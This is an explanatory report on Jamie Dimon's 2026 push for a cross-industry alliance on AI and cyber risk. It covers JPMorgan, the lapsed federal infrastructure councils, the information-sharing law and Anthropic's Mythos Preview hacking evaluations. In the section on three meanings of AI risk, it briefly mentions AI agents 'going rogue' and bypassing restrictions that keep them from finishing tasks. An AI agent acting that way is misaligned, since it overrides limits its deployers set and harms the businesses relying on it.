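# Jamie Dimon's 2026 Push for Shared AI Safeguards Across US Industry

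## Dimon, JPMorgan and the terms of the debate

In early August 2026, Reuters reported that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, was personally calling the heads of other American companies to ask them to join a common effort on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He was building on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI), which JPMorgan and eight other large finance, communications and energy companies had launched in February to work on shared cybersecurity risks, according to Utility Dive. Private Banker International reported that the outreach had begun in July and covered more than 40 companies, including banks, water and power utilities, airlines and railroads. The news drew notice because few chief executives had publicly warned about advanced AI, and the head of the country's largest bank was now trying to organize the others. It was also unusual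 for such an effort to come from a company that uses AI models on a large scale, and plans to keep doing so, rather than one that makes its living selling them.

### The bank and its chief executive

JPMorgan had $5.0 trillion in assets and $375 billion in stockholders' equity on 30 June 2026 (JPMorganChase, 2026). Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, told investors that the bank serves over 86 million US customers and processes about $12 trillion of payments a day (JPMorganChase, *2026 Company Update Transcript*, 2026). It employs more than 320,000 people in 66 countries. The bank earned $15.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Saini and Anand, *JPMorgan's profit rises on investment banking, trading strength*, 2026), which was less than analysts had expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026).

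Barnum put the technology budget for 2026 at about $19.8 billion, 10% more than the year before and just under a fifth of the bank's expected costs of $105 billion. He listed AI initiatives among several areas of continuing investment, along with the systems for Apple's credit card, but didn't say how much the bank would spend on them. Shortages caused by the AI boom have raised the price of the memory chips the bank buys, while some of the $600 million in savings that Barnum reported came from using AI.

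On an earnings call in January, the Wells Fargo analyst Mike Mayo asked for detail on AI-linked costs and any early returns, and Dimon answered "Trust me", as Kawa recounted in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon on the bank's plans to boost spending*. A month later, Dimon said that the bank's AI investments and their payoff were both difficult to measure, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. The $19.8 billion is therefore best read as a loose upper bound on what JPMorgan spends on AI.

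The research firm Evident, which scores banks on AI talent, innovation, leadership and transparency, ranked JPMorgan first again in October 2026, ahead of Capital One and the Canadian bank RBC (Crosman, *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens*, 2026). But in July the bank said it was advising workers to think twice about their AI usage (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage*, 2026).

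Dimon expresses both enthusiasm and worry about AI, sometimes on the same day. In May 2026, on stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he said he had tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over the weekend. He had asked it about asset swaps and Treasury bid-ask spreads, and he said it built him a huge, accurate dashboard in 20 minutes (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune (2026) article quoted him as saying, "Cyber is our biggest risk." He recalled having warned earlier that AI would make it worse.

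By July Dimon was using stronger language. At a defense and innovation summit in Pennsylvania he spoke about Mythos, Anthropic's restricted line of models for finding software flaws, and said "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals". Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic's Mythos AI risks are a 'real issue'* (2026) adds that he wanted access to such capabilities controlled and thought the US government was on top of the matter. JPMorgan was in the select group that had received Mythos in April, so Dimon was calling for controls on a technology his own company could already use. His argument may still be right, but a company without access could fairly ask who would decide which companies get it.

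Dimon is less enthusiastic about the economics of AI than many of his peers. InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026) reports that he expects customers to capture much of the benefit and has played down any near-term lift to the bank's margins. He also warned in May that AI will eventually cut jobs in finance, according to FStech's *JPMorgan chief 'scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group'*. The article adds that he is reportedly planning his succession, which may matter for the effort because it began with his phone calls.

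### The Security and Resiliency Initiative

JPMorgan has a business reason, apart from AI, to care about American infrastructure. In October 2025, nine months before the calls began, it announced the Security and Resiliency Initiative, a ten-year, $1.5 trillion plan to "facilitate, finance and invest in" industries it considers essential to national security and economic resilience. The plan covers supply chains and advanced manufacturing, defense and aerospace, energy (including battery storage and power grid resilience), and "frontier and strategic technologies," including AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing.

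At most $500 billion of the $1.5 trillion total is new, because JPMorgan had already planned to finance or arrange about $1 trillion for clients in these industries over the decade. The bank would not be risking its own money on the whole sum, since "facilitate" ordinarily covers deals in which a bank raises funds for a client from other investors. Direct stakes in companies come to no more than $10 billion, under 1% of the total.

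Dimon chairs the outside council that advises on the plan. *Jamie Dimon taps Jeff Bezos, Michael Dell, and Ford CEO Jim Farley* (Paoli, 2025) lists members including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Michael Dell, Ford's chief executive Jim Farley, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. The bank has also hired from government. Reuters' *JPMorgan taps CHIPS, defense officials for $1.5 trillion security initiative push* (2026) names Kevin Quinn, who came from the Commerce Department's semiconductor program, as head of the technology part.

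Barnum told investors in February that the initiative and JPMorgan's community work "deliver significant commercial benefits". The bank serves more than 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, so many of the executives on Dimon's list very probably came from companies that were already clients or that the bank would like to finance.

JPMorgan shares the public's interest in a reliable grid, because it lends to power companies and loses money when the grid fails. But its interests and the public's can conflict over regulation. In the October announcement, JPMorgan promised to press for permitting, procurement and other rules "conducive to growth", and Dimon named "excessive regulations" among the obstacles to American security. The ACI's founders meant it to deal with government as well as with companies, so helping to lead it gives the bank a second channel to officials.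 The press accounts of the August calls do not suggest that Dimon used them to sell the bank's services, but the bank's interest is still a reason to judge the alliance by what it does.

### The vocabulary

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would do serious harm to a country, such as power, water, payments and telecommunications. If a town's water plant closes for a day, for example, the hospital is in trouble by evening. People who spoke to Reuters said cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had made Dimon's push more urgent. These systems also depend on one another, which specialists call cross-sector dependency. A card payment in a supermarket needs electricity at the till and a working telephone or data line before it can reach a bank. This dependency is the simplest explanation of why a banker would call a railroad.

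A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as newer ones surpass it. Most frontier models grew out of the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Plenty of AI is far less capable. Barnum pointed out that older machine learning has helped JPMorgan with marketing and fraud detection for many years. Comparisons between AI and missiles don't refer to systems like these.

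An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using software and accounts on someone's behalf. An ordinary chatbot asked about a holiday lists some flights, while an agent compares them, logs in to the airline's site and pays with the traveler's card. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which does no damage until a person acts on it, an agent's mistake may already have cost money by the time anyone looks. Banks are now adopting agents. In JPMorganChase's *Future-Ready by Design*, the chief operating officer, Jennifer Piepszak, describes a new Employee Assistant through which staff can "get help and take action across the firm", and in May Anthropic began selling a set of agents built for financial companies.

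In that sale, Anthropic is the developer, the company that builds an AI model. A bank that uses the model in its business is the deployer. Responsibility is divided roughly as it is between a carmaker, which answers for the brakes, and a taxi firm, which answers for the driver and the servicing, though after a crash they may disagree about who was at fault. The distinction is less clear at JPMorgan, which built its own internal platform, LLM Suite, to give employees access to generative AI. In policy debates, though, the bank sides with the deployers. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November JPMorgan, General Motors and Pfizer were among the companies asking for more influence over AI policy on behalf of businesses that use the technology.

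Companies in the same sector can already warn each other of threats through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Much of what an ISAC sends is routine. On 2 July 2026, for example, the water sector's center, WaterISAC, posted *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a short summary, marked as free to share, of an announcement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because each ISAC serves one sector, a warning that starts among water utilities has no automatic route to banks.

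These centers mostly warn about a sequence of three events in software. A vulnerability is a flaw, an exploit is a way of using that flaw to attack, and a patch is the change that removes it. Suppose a make of front-door lock opens when someone pushes a bent hairpin into it. The weakness in the lock is the vulnerability, the hairpin trick is the exploit, and the manufacturer's replacement part is the patch, which protects only the houses where someone has fitted it.

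Infrastructure companies struggle with that last step. A phone can install its update overnight and restart in two minutes. The operator of a power plant or a payment system has to test a patch first and then find an hour when the system can safely stop, and attackers exploit the flaw in the meantime. On 14 July CISA and other US agencies warned that Russian attackers were targeting vulnerable networking devices in communications, energy and finance, according to S&P Global. A model that finds flaws quickly helps whichever side has it first, since each flaw is both something for defenders to fix and a way in for attackers.

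### Three meanings of "AI risk"

"AI risk" refers to three different dangers in this debate, and a company that has dealt with one may have done nothing about the others.

The danger in Dimon's remark about missiles is attackers using AI. Someone outside the company uses a capable model to find a vulnerability or write an exploit faster, or with less skill, than before. The victim need not use AI. A small water utility with twenty-year-old control software is exposed simply because it is connected. The defenses are shared warnings, quicker patching and some limit on who can use the strongest models, and most of these work better when companies and governments act together.

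A company's own AI can also fail without an attacker. An agent can misread an instruction and pay the wrong supplier, or bypass a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *JPMorgan CEO Leads 40-Company Effort to Tackle AI Risks* places Dimon's call "in the aftermath of AI agents going rogue", which refers to this danger rather than the missile one. Preventing these failures is mainly up to the deployer, who decides which accounts an agent can access and which payments need a human signature. Piepszak makes a similar point when she writes that security has to grow along with the agents.

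Dependence on a few AI suppliers is another risk. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to cut off access worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards. Any business that had built a daily process on the models lost access to them, even though nobody had attacked the business and the models had not broken down. A company needs a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand in case this happens.

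An event can belong under more than one of these headings. A fraudster who tricks a bank's agent into paying a false invoice is an attacker, but the bank also gave the agent too much freedom. If twenty banks depend on the same model, a fault in it causes failures at all of them at once, turning a company's problem into one for the financial system.

Early accounts of Dimon's effort do not make clear which danger he had most in mind. The ACI's August statement referred to "growing cyber threats", which suggests a concern with attackers. People who described the plan to Reuters gave it the wider purpose of reaching a common understanding of how companies are using AI, what risks that may create and what safeguards it may need. That would also cover the members' own systems. Neither description mentions dependence on suppliers, although Anthropic's customers had lost access to its best models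 only weeks before.

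## 2025 to May 2026: federal partnerships end and companies form an alliance

The companies that launched the ACI in February 2026 were reacting mainly to events in Washington and little to AI. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the main forum where infrastructure companies and officials planned together, and cut back the agency that ran it. Congress then allowed a lapse in the law that protects companies when they share warnings. The founders wanted an organization that could keep working despite these changes, although only a government can supply some of what they had lost, such as secret intelligence and legal protection.

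### CIPAC and the cuts at CISA

The forum was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) established it on 24 March 2006, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). CIPAC was a legal umbrella over many smaller councils. Each of the 16 sectors that the government considers critical had one council for companies and another for the officials responsible for that sector. A further council handled issues that crossed sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, an article by the former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, explains that members used these councils to exchange information, identify shared priorities and agree on recommendations.

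Two kinds of law complicate such meetings. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a group that advises a federal agency must normally announce its meetings and open them to the public, but utilities don't want to describe their control rooms' weak points publicly. Successive secretaries of homeland security therefore exempted CIPAC from the act, according to the department's 2024 renewal notice.

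Antitrust law is the other difficulty, because it forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm competition. If the security chiefs of four power companies learned that one brand of control equipment had a dangerous flaw and agreed to stop buying it until the manufacturer fixed it, their agreement might be sensible security, but it would also look a lot like a boycott. A meeting that the government calls and officials attend is hard to mistake for collusion. According to Utility Dive, CIPAC let industry and government leaders meet privately without antitrust concerns.

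The government also provided information. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes how the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies used CIPAC to work with the owners of water, power, internet and telephone systems on attacks and software flaws.

DHS renewed CIPAC's charter for two years in September 2024 but canceled the council in March 2025, when Kristi Noem, then the secretary, was closing many of the department's advisory bodies. The administration gave little explanation. According to CyberScoop, infrastructure operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and federal support they had come to expect.

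The cuts at CISA made the loss worse. Utility Dive writes that the administration "purged" the agency throughout 2025, considered shutting down the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and encouraged states to take over protecting local utilities. CISA still published guidance on keeping services running in a crisis and planned to assess how well individual operators could cope, but it had fewer people to carry out the assessments.

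Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had begun adding context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogs. He attributed both changes to lower "staffing and dollars". The missing context matters most to small companies. A utility with two security staff can't install every patch at once, and it relies on outside descriptions of the flaws to decide which patch to install first.

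### ANCHOR-CI, the replacement

Companies waited more than a year for a new framework. CyberScoop first reported the plan in January 2026, but the government was still not answering operators' questions about it in May. On 1 July, DHS published a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a think-tank brief, points out that Chinese hackers were seeking lasting access to American infrastructure, which US officials believe would let them disrupt services in a future crisis. By then, Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem. A source told CyberScoop that Mullin sympathized with operators who felt the department had abandoned them, and that he wanted to repair the relationship.

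Legally, ANCHOR-CI closely resembles its predecessor, CIPAC. Both were exempt from public transparency rules from the start, although CyberScoop presents ANCHOR-CI's exemption as a key difference. Both also rest on Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which allows the secretary to create advisory bodies and exempt them. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports an initial term of two years, which the secretary may extend. A future secretary could close ANCHOR-CI as suddenly as Noem's department closed CIPAC, and companies have to allow for that when deciding how much to invest in the new councils.

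ANCHOR-CI provides for a wider range of councils, with cross-sector, industry and regional ones as well as sector councils. Murray welcomes this in HSToday, because cloud providers, data center operators and space companies support several sectors without fitting into any one of them. Regional councils also make sense because the Gulf Coast prepares for hurricanes and the West for wildfires. The drawback is the number of meetings, since a company with sites across the country probably can't send people to every regional council.

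The larger change is that under ANCHOR-CI, CISA must approve the industry councils and their member organizations, leaders and outside experts, and its director can appoint further participants. Under CIPAC, the councils mostly organized themselves, and some admitted only senior people from operating companies while others included trade associations. Murray writes that supporters may see more consistency and accountability in CISA's new powers, while critics may see bureaucracy and a threat to candid discussion. The notice also left out much of what CIPAC's charter had covered, including rules on ethics, meetings, membership lists and records, which Murray expects to appear in later bylaws.

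Murray has a stake in the outcome because she runs the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, a nonprofit that hopes for a role in the new system. Her concern about independence is still fair. A company will hesitate to tell CISA that the agency's warnings arrive late if CISA also decides whether the company keeps its seat. The ACI has the same problem, because its obvious place in the federal structure is a cross-sector council, and it needs CISA's approval to take part in one.

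### The 2015 information-sharing law

CIPAC gave companies a protected setting for discussions, while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the data they send to one another and to the government. Congress passed the act after hackers breached the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the records of federal employees. Sharing is voluntary. Companies typically share the internet address an attack came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, which other companies can block before the attacker reaches them.

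Each of the main protections answers a reason that a company's lawyer might give for keeping quiet:

- A customer or business partner might sue over what the company monitored or passed on. The law limits the company's liability.
- Competitors who exchange information might face an antitrust case. SIFMA's *America’s Critical Infrastructure Sectors Urge Congress to Reauthorize Cybersecurity Information-Sharing Law*, a statement from the securities industry's trade association, describes an exemption covering exchanges between private companies.
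- A journalist or a rival might ask the government for a copy of the report. The law exempts shared data from public disclosure requests, as Inside Privacy notes.
- An opponent in court might argue that by sharing a document the company gave up its right to keep legal advice confidential. The law guards against that too.
- A regulator might use the company's own warning against it. Hunton, a law firm, lists protections related to regulatory use, together with permission to monitor networks and operate defenses.

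The antitrust exemption applies to companies sharing signs of a cyber threat, so two banks can safely swap an attacker's internet address. It is much less clear whether it would cover the same banks comparing their plans for AI agents or agreeing on terms to demand from AI developers. Dimon's later effort also concerned how companies use AI themselves. Discussions of that kind would probably fall outside the exemption, and the companies would need ordinary antitrust advice first.

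Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that the law's existing definitions apply to much of what AI requires. But he wanted Congress to update them, for instance to mention distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a copy on them. He suggested renewing the law unchanged for a medium term to give lawmakers time to revise the definitions.

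Congress has renewed the law only for short periods. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed for about six weeks. On 12 November, the bill that ended the government shutdown extended it through 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending act on 3 February that extended it to the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the next extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

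The February act also covered the gap retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A company that had kept sharing information in October 2025 therefore regained its protection four months later. But its lawyers could not have known this in October, and a cautious company would have stopped sharing. Companies had neither the law nor CIPAC from 1 October to 12 November, and again for the few days before the February signing.

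Before the law first lapsed, industry groups predicted serious harm. In March 2025, the month DHS canceled CIPAC, associations of banks, power companies and technology firms told congressional leaders that expiry could have a "chilling effect" on the exchange of warnings. Thirteen groups repeated the point in September, according to SIFMA's *Industry Groups Call on Congress to Renew Critical Cybersecurity Law* (2025). When Congress extended the law in November, Cybersecurity Dive said businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume because the next expiry date was so close. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) said the short renewals and lapses made long-term planning difficult.

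There is less evidence of actual harm. Daniel said in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting or expanding their sharing, and that the fight had drawn attention away from other cybersecurity policy. His organization consists of companies that already share, so he would notice if they stopped, but he knows less about companies that never began. Most likely, established exchanges continued while new ones formed more slowly. That slowdown would hurt an effort like the ACI's, which depends on companies in different sectors starting to share with one another.

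Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the law itself. The House Homeland Security Committee voted 25–0 for a ten-year renewal in September 2025, and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the law through fiscal 2035. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, who wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He also objects to past work on online content by the agency CISA. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which is also abbreviated CISA. The Trump administration's own cyber officials have asked for a simple extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

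By late 2026 AI had become one of the main arguments for renewing the cyber threat-sharing law. On 1 November, 35 business groups, led by the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill. They wrote that advanced AI can "identify and exploit software vulnerabilities at machine speed", which leaves defenders less time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. Banks and utilities were among the industries behind the request, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

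The House has passed its version of the defense bill with the ten-year extension, by 216 votes to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. The Senate version does not include the extension. As of early December 2026, the law is in force, but it and federal funding both expire on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, describes another stopgap into February or March as the most likely outcome. Earlier stopgaps also extended the law, so another probably would too. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January. But Peters is retiring, and the companies may have to wait for a new chair to take up the matter.

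### From the Tri-Sector group to the ACI

The ACI grew out of the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group, which had brought together leaders from energy, finance and telecommunications for more than a decade. The group helped shape the recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to propose a national cybersecurity strategy. But its members kept finding that each industry planned mostly for itself. "We still weren't getting to the cross-sector component," Michele Guido, the ACI's executive director, said in an interview for *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026).

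Companies knew how to prepare for a severe hurricane, but the group's annual exercises had shown that the same plans worked poorly when several emergencies happened at once. Guido said of such a combination, "That's not how we plan." A hurricane strikes a limited area, so crews from elsewhere can come and help. If a cyberattack hits at the same time, the people and equipment that would normally travel to the disaster may be needed at home.

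These problems were older than the second Trump administration, so the companies might have reorganized anyway. Guido nevertheless named the "changing landscape" in Washington as a reason for acting, and Utility Dive's account puts considerable weight on the end of CIPAC and the cuts at CISA. In February 2026 the group became a nonprofit that could recruit members. Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, in its launch announcement, named nine founders:

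| Sector | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Financial services | AIG, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard |
| Communications | AT&T, Lumen Technologies |
| Energy | Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company, Xcel Energy |

All nine founding members came from the old group's three sectors. None came from water or transportation, which the alliance covers today, or from information technology as a separate sector.

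JPMorgan had a leading position from the beginning, as Ben Flatgard, who runs cybersecurity policy at the bank, became the ACI's chairman. Guido is the strategic security policy director at Southern Company, and Tom Fanning, the chairman of the executive committee, is a former chief executive there. The three most visible leaders of a group that hoped to represent infrastructure in general therefore came from a bank and a power company. When Dimon began calling other chief executives in July, he was inviting them to join an organization that one of his employees already chaired.

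Flatgard based his case for the alliance on the fact that private companies run most American infrastructure (nearly 85%, according to Mastercard's chief security officer, Michael Lashlee). He said they "can't outsource that responsibility" to the government. He thought the best-funded companies had become very good at security within their own industries, and that the remaining danger came from their dependence on one another.

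#### The four pillars

In May the ACI's leaders described an 18-month plan with four pillars. The first is to analyze cross-sector dependencies. The alliance intends to publish a white paper on how each sector operates and how the sectors can work together. It is also interested in technologies that many industries rely on but rarely think about, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables. A company can list its own suppliers, but it can't easily see that its backup telephone provider and its power company depend on the same cable.

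The second pillar is a joint response to what the ACI calls a "polycrisis", a national emergency that threatens many kinds of infrastructure at once and does both physical and digital damage. Guido wants a protocol that sets out in advance who makes the important decisions. The federal government has long had plans to keep itself running in a catastrophe, and she asked what the equivalent would be for infrastructure. After a wide blackout, for example, a power company needs telephone lines to coordinate its crews, while the telephone company needs electricity to restore the lines. Somebody has to decide which substation to restore first, and some customers will have to wait. The ACI is working with CISA to extend the agency's incident-response playbooks to cases like this.

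Under the third pillar, companies would support government operations against attackers, partly by sharing more information. The fourth is advice to policymakers on laws and regulations, which the ACI's leaders said would remain important even as companies did more for themselves.

These were still plans in May, when the alliance was setting up working groups, choosing pilot projects and reviewing applications. It was considering regional trials that might include water plants, health clinics and military bases. It did not intend to admit everyone, and preferred operators with enough resources to contribute to its projects. This probably makes the ACI more effective in its early years, but it leaves out many of the small utilities that most need help. Flatgard said the alliance would consult these utilities and that, even where they were "less sophisticated in cyber", larger companies could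 learn from their experience in handling crises.

### Objections and replies

Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which circulates threat warnings among hospitals and other health organizations, told Utility Dive that the ISACs already provide threat intelligence together with knowledge of their own sectors. He warned that "duplicating or bypassing that ecosystem would risk confusion for operators". A hospital's security team that receives two versions of a warning, with different advice on what to shut down, loses time comparing them.

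Flatgard replied that the ACI did not want to duplicate existing sector bodies, and its leaders had been talking to the ISACs and sector councils to reassure them. The first two pillars support his claim, since no ISAC is responsible for working out how a power failure would spread through banking and telecommunications. The expanded information sharing promised in the third pillar is harder to distinguish from what ISACs do. Weiss's objection also applies beyond the ISACs, because Murray's center describes itself much as the ACI does, as an industry-led nonprofit working across sectors.

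Brian Harrell, a former assistant director for infrastructure security at CISA, favored the companies organizing themselves. Without that, he said, the country faced "unprecedented visibility gaps in its most vital systems". He accepted that an industry alliance could in theory move faster than a federal agency, but warned that without federal oversight such groups lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust immunity they used to rely on. A company that detects an intruder in its own network usually doesn't know what spy agencies have learned about the intruder's next target.

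The ACI's leaders largely conceded this. "We need the government's help to be successful," Flatgard said. Guido wanted a replacement for CIPAC but thought the alliance had to go ahead without one. That is reasonable for some of the work, since companies can map their dependencies and rehearse a blackout without secret intelligence. Harrell's objection still holds for the third pillar, where the ACI would be helping the government against foreign attackers and would need to know what the government knows. ANCHOR-CI has since reopened a route for such exchanges, but the legal protection for sharing threat data still depends on a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

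### AI in the original mission

These plans barely involved AI. The February launch announcement cited geopolitical tensions and "sophisticated cyber and physical threats" but did not mention AI. The May article mentioned it only because undersea cables connect the data centers used for AI and cloud computing. By then, JPMorgan had had access to Mythos for about a month.

Some of the original program could still help with AI-related dangers. A plan for restarting power and payments is useful whether a person or a model found the flaw that brought them down, and the study of shared dependencies could include AI suppliers. But none of the four pillars dealt with mistakes by a member's own AI agents, so the companies would have to add that work if they wanted the alliance to cover it.

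## April to July 2026: a new AI model alarms the banks

On 7 April 2026, when the ACI was barely two months old, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. The same day, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about it. Dimon missed that meeting, but over the next three months he spoke about the model in increasingly alarming terms.

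### Project Glasswing

News of the model had leaked in March. Pringle (2026) recounts in *For years, the risk Jamie Dimon was most concerned about was geopolitics* that a draft Anthropic blog post was in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. The draft warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, and investors sold shares in software and financial companies after Fortune reported the leak.

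Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which had not set out to build a hacking tool, and know how it trained the model. If they are right, other developers can expect the same skill to appear in their own models, since those developers are all pursuing the same improvements.

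Anthropic offered the model to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. Its launch notice, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. JPMorgan was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, plus $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, the freely shared code that companies build into their own products.

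The partners were supposed to find and fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

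### Test results

Anthropic's own tests showed that Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The new model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training could request an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning.

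The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which required breaking into a prepared system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

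These networks were easier to attack than a real bank's. AISI had directed the model to attack and given it access to them, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended companies, but AISI couldn't say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

A month later, on 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported stronger results. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which involves industrial control equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had failed the second simulation without reaching the industrial part. The second result is probably more worrying for an alliance whose founders include power companies, although this simulated network had no defenders either.

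AISI also tracks the length of tasks that the best models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released within weeks of Mythos, then both exceeded the faster trend. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, quotes AISI success rates on expert exercises of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. At least one competitor had therefore caught up with Mythos on this measure before Anthropic made its 6-to-12-month forecast.

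On 22 May Anthropic reported what the program had found so far, in an update with the same main title as the launch notice. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of that total, because the partners keep the details private until they have fixed the flaws. Anthropic gave more information about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

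| Stage of the open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, found that 91% of the checked flaws were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Carlini and colleagues had reported in April that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two severity figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the one from the larger sample is lower.

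In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. To examine whether the claims were hype, the research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and it concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Epoch AI's findings and AISI's tests together are good evidence of the model's abilities. Schneier's complaint applies more to the reported number of flaws, for which the public still relies largely on Anthropic's word.

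### The Treasury meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bankers at the Treasury on 7 April. They arranged the meeting at short notice, while many of the executives were in Washington for a gathering of the Financial Services Forum, the big banks' advocacy group. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names those summoned as Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Dimon was also invited but couldn't attend, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*.

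The officials told the executives to take Mythos seriously and to run it against their own systems. They did not describe a specific threat to any bank, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon testing the model. BNY was too, its chief executive, Robin Vince, confirmed that month. JPMorgan had been the only bank publicly named as having access, but that lasted only a matter of days.

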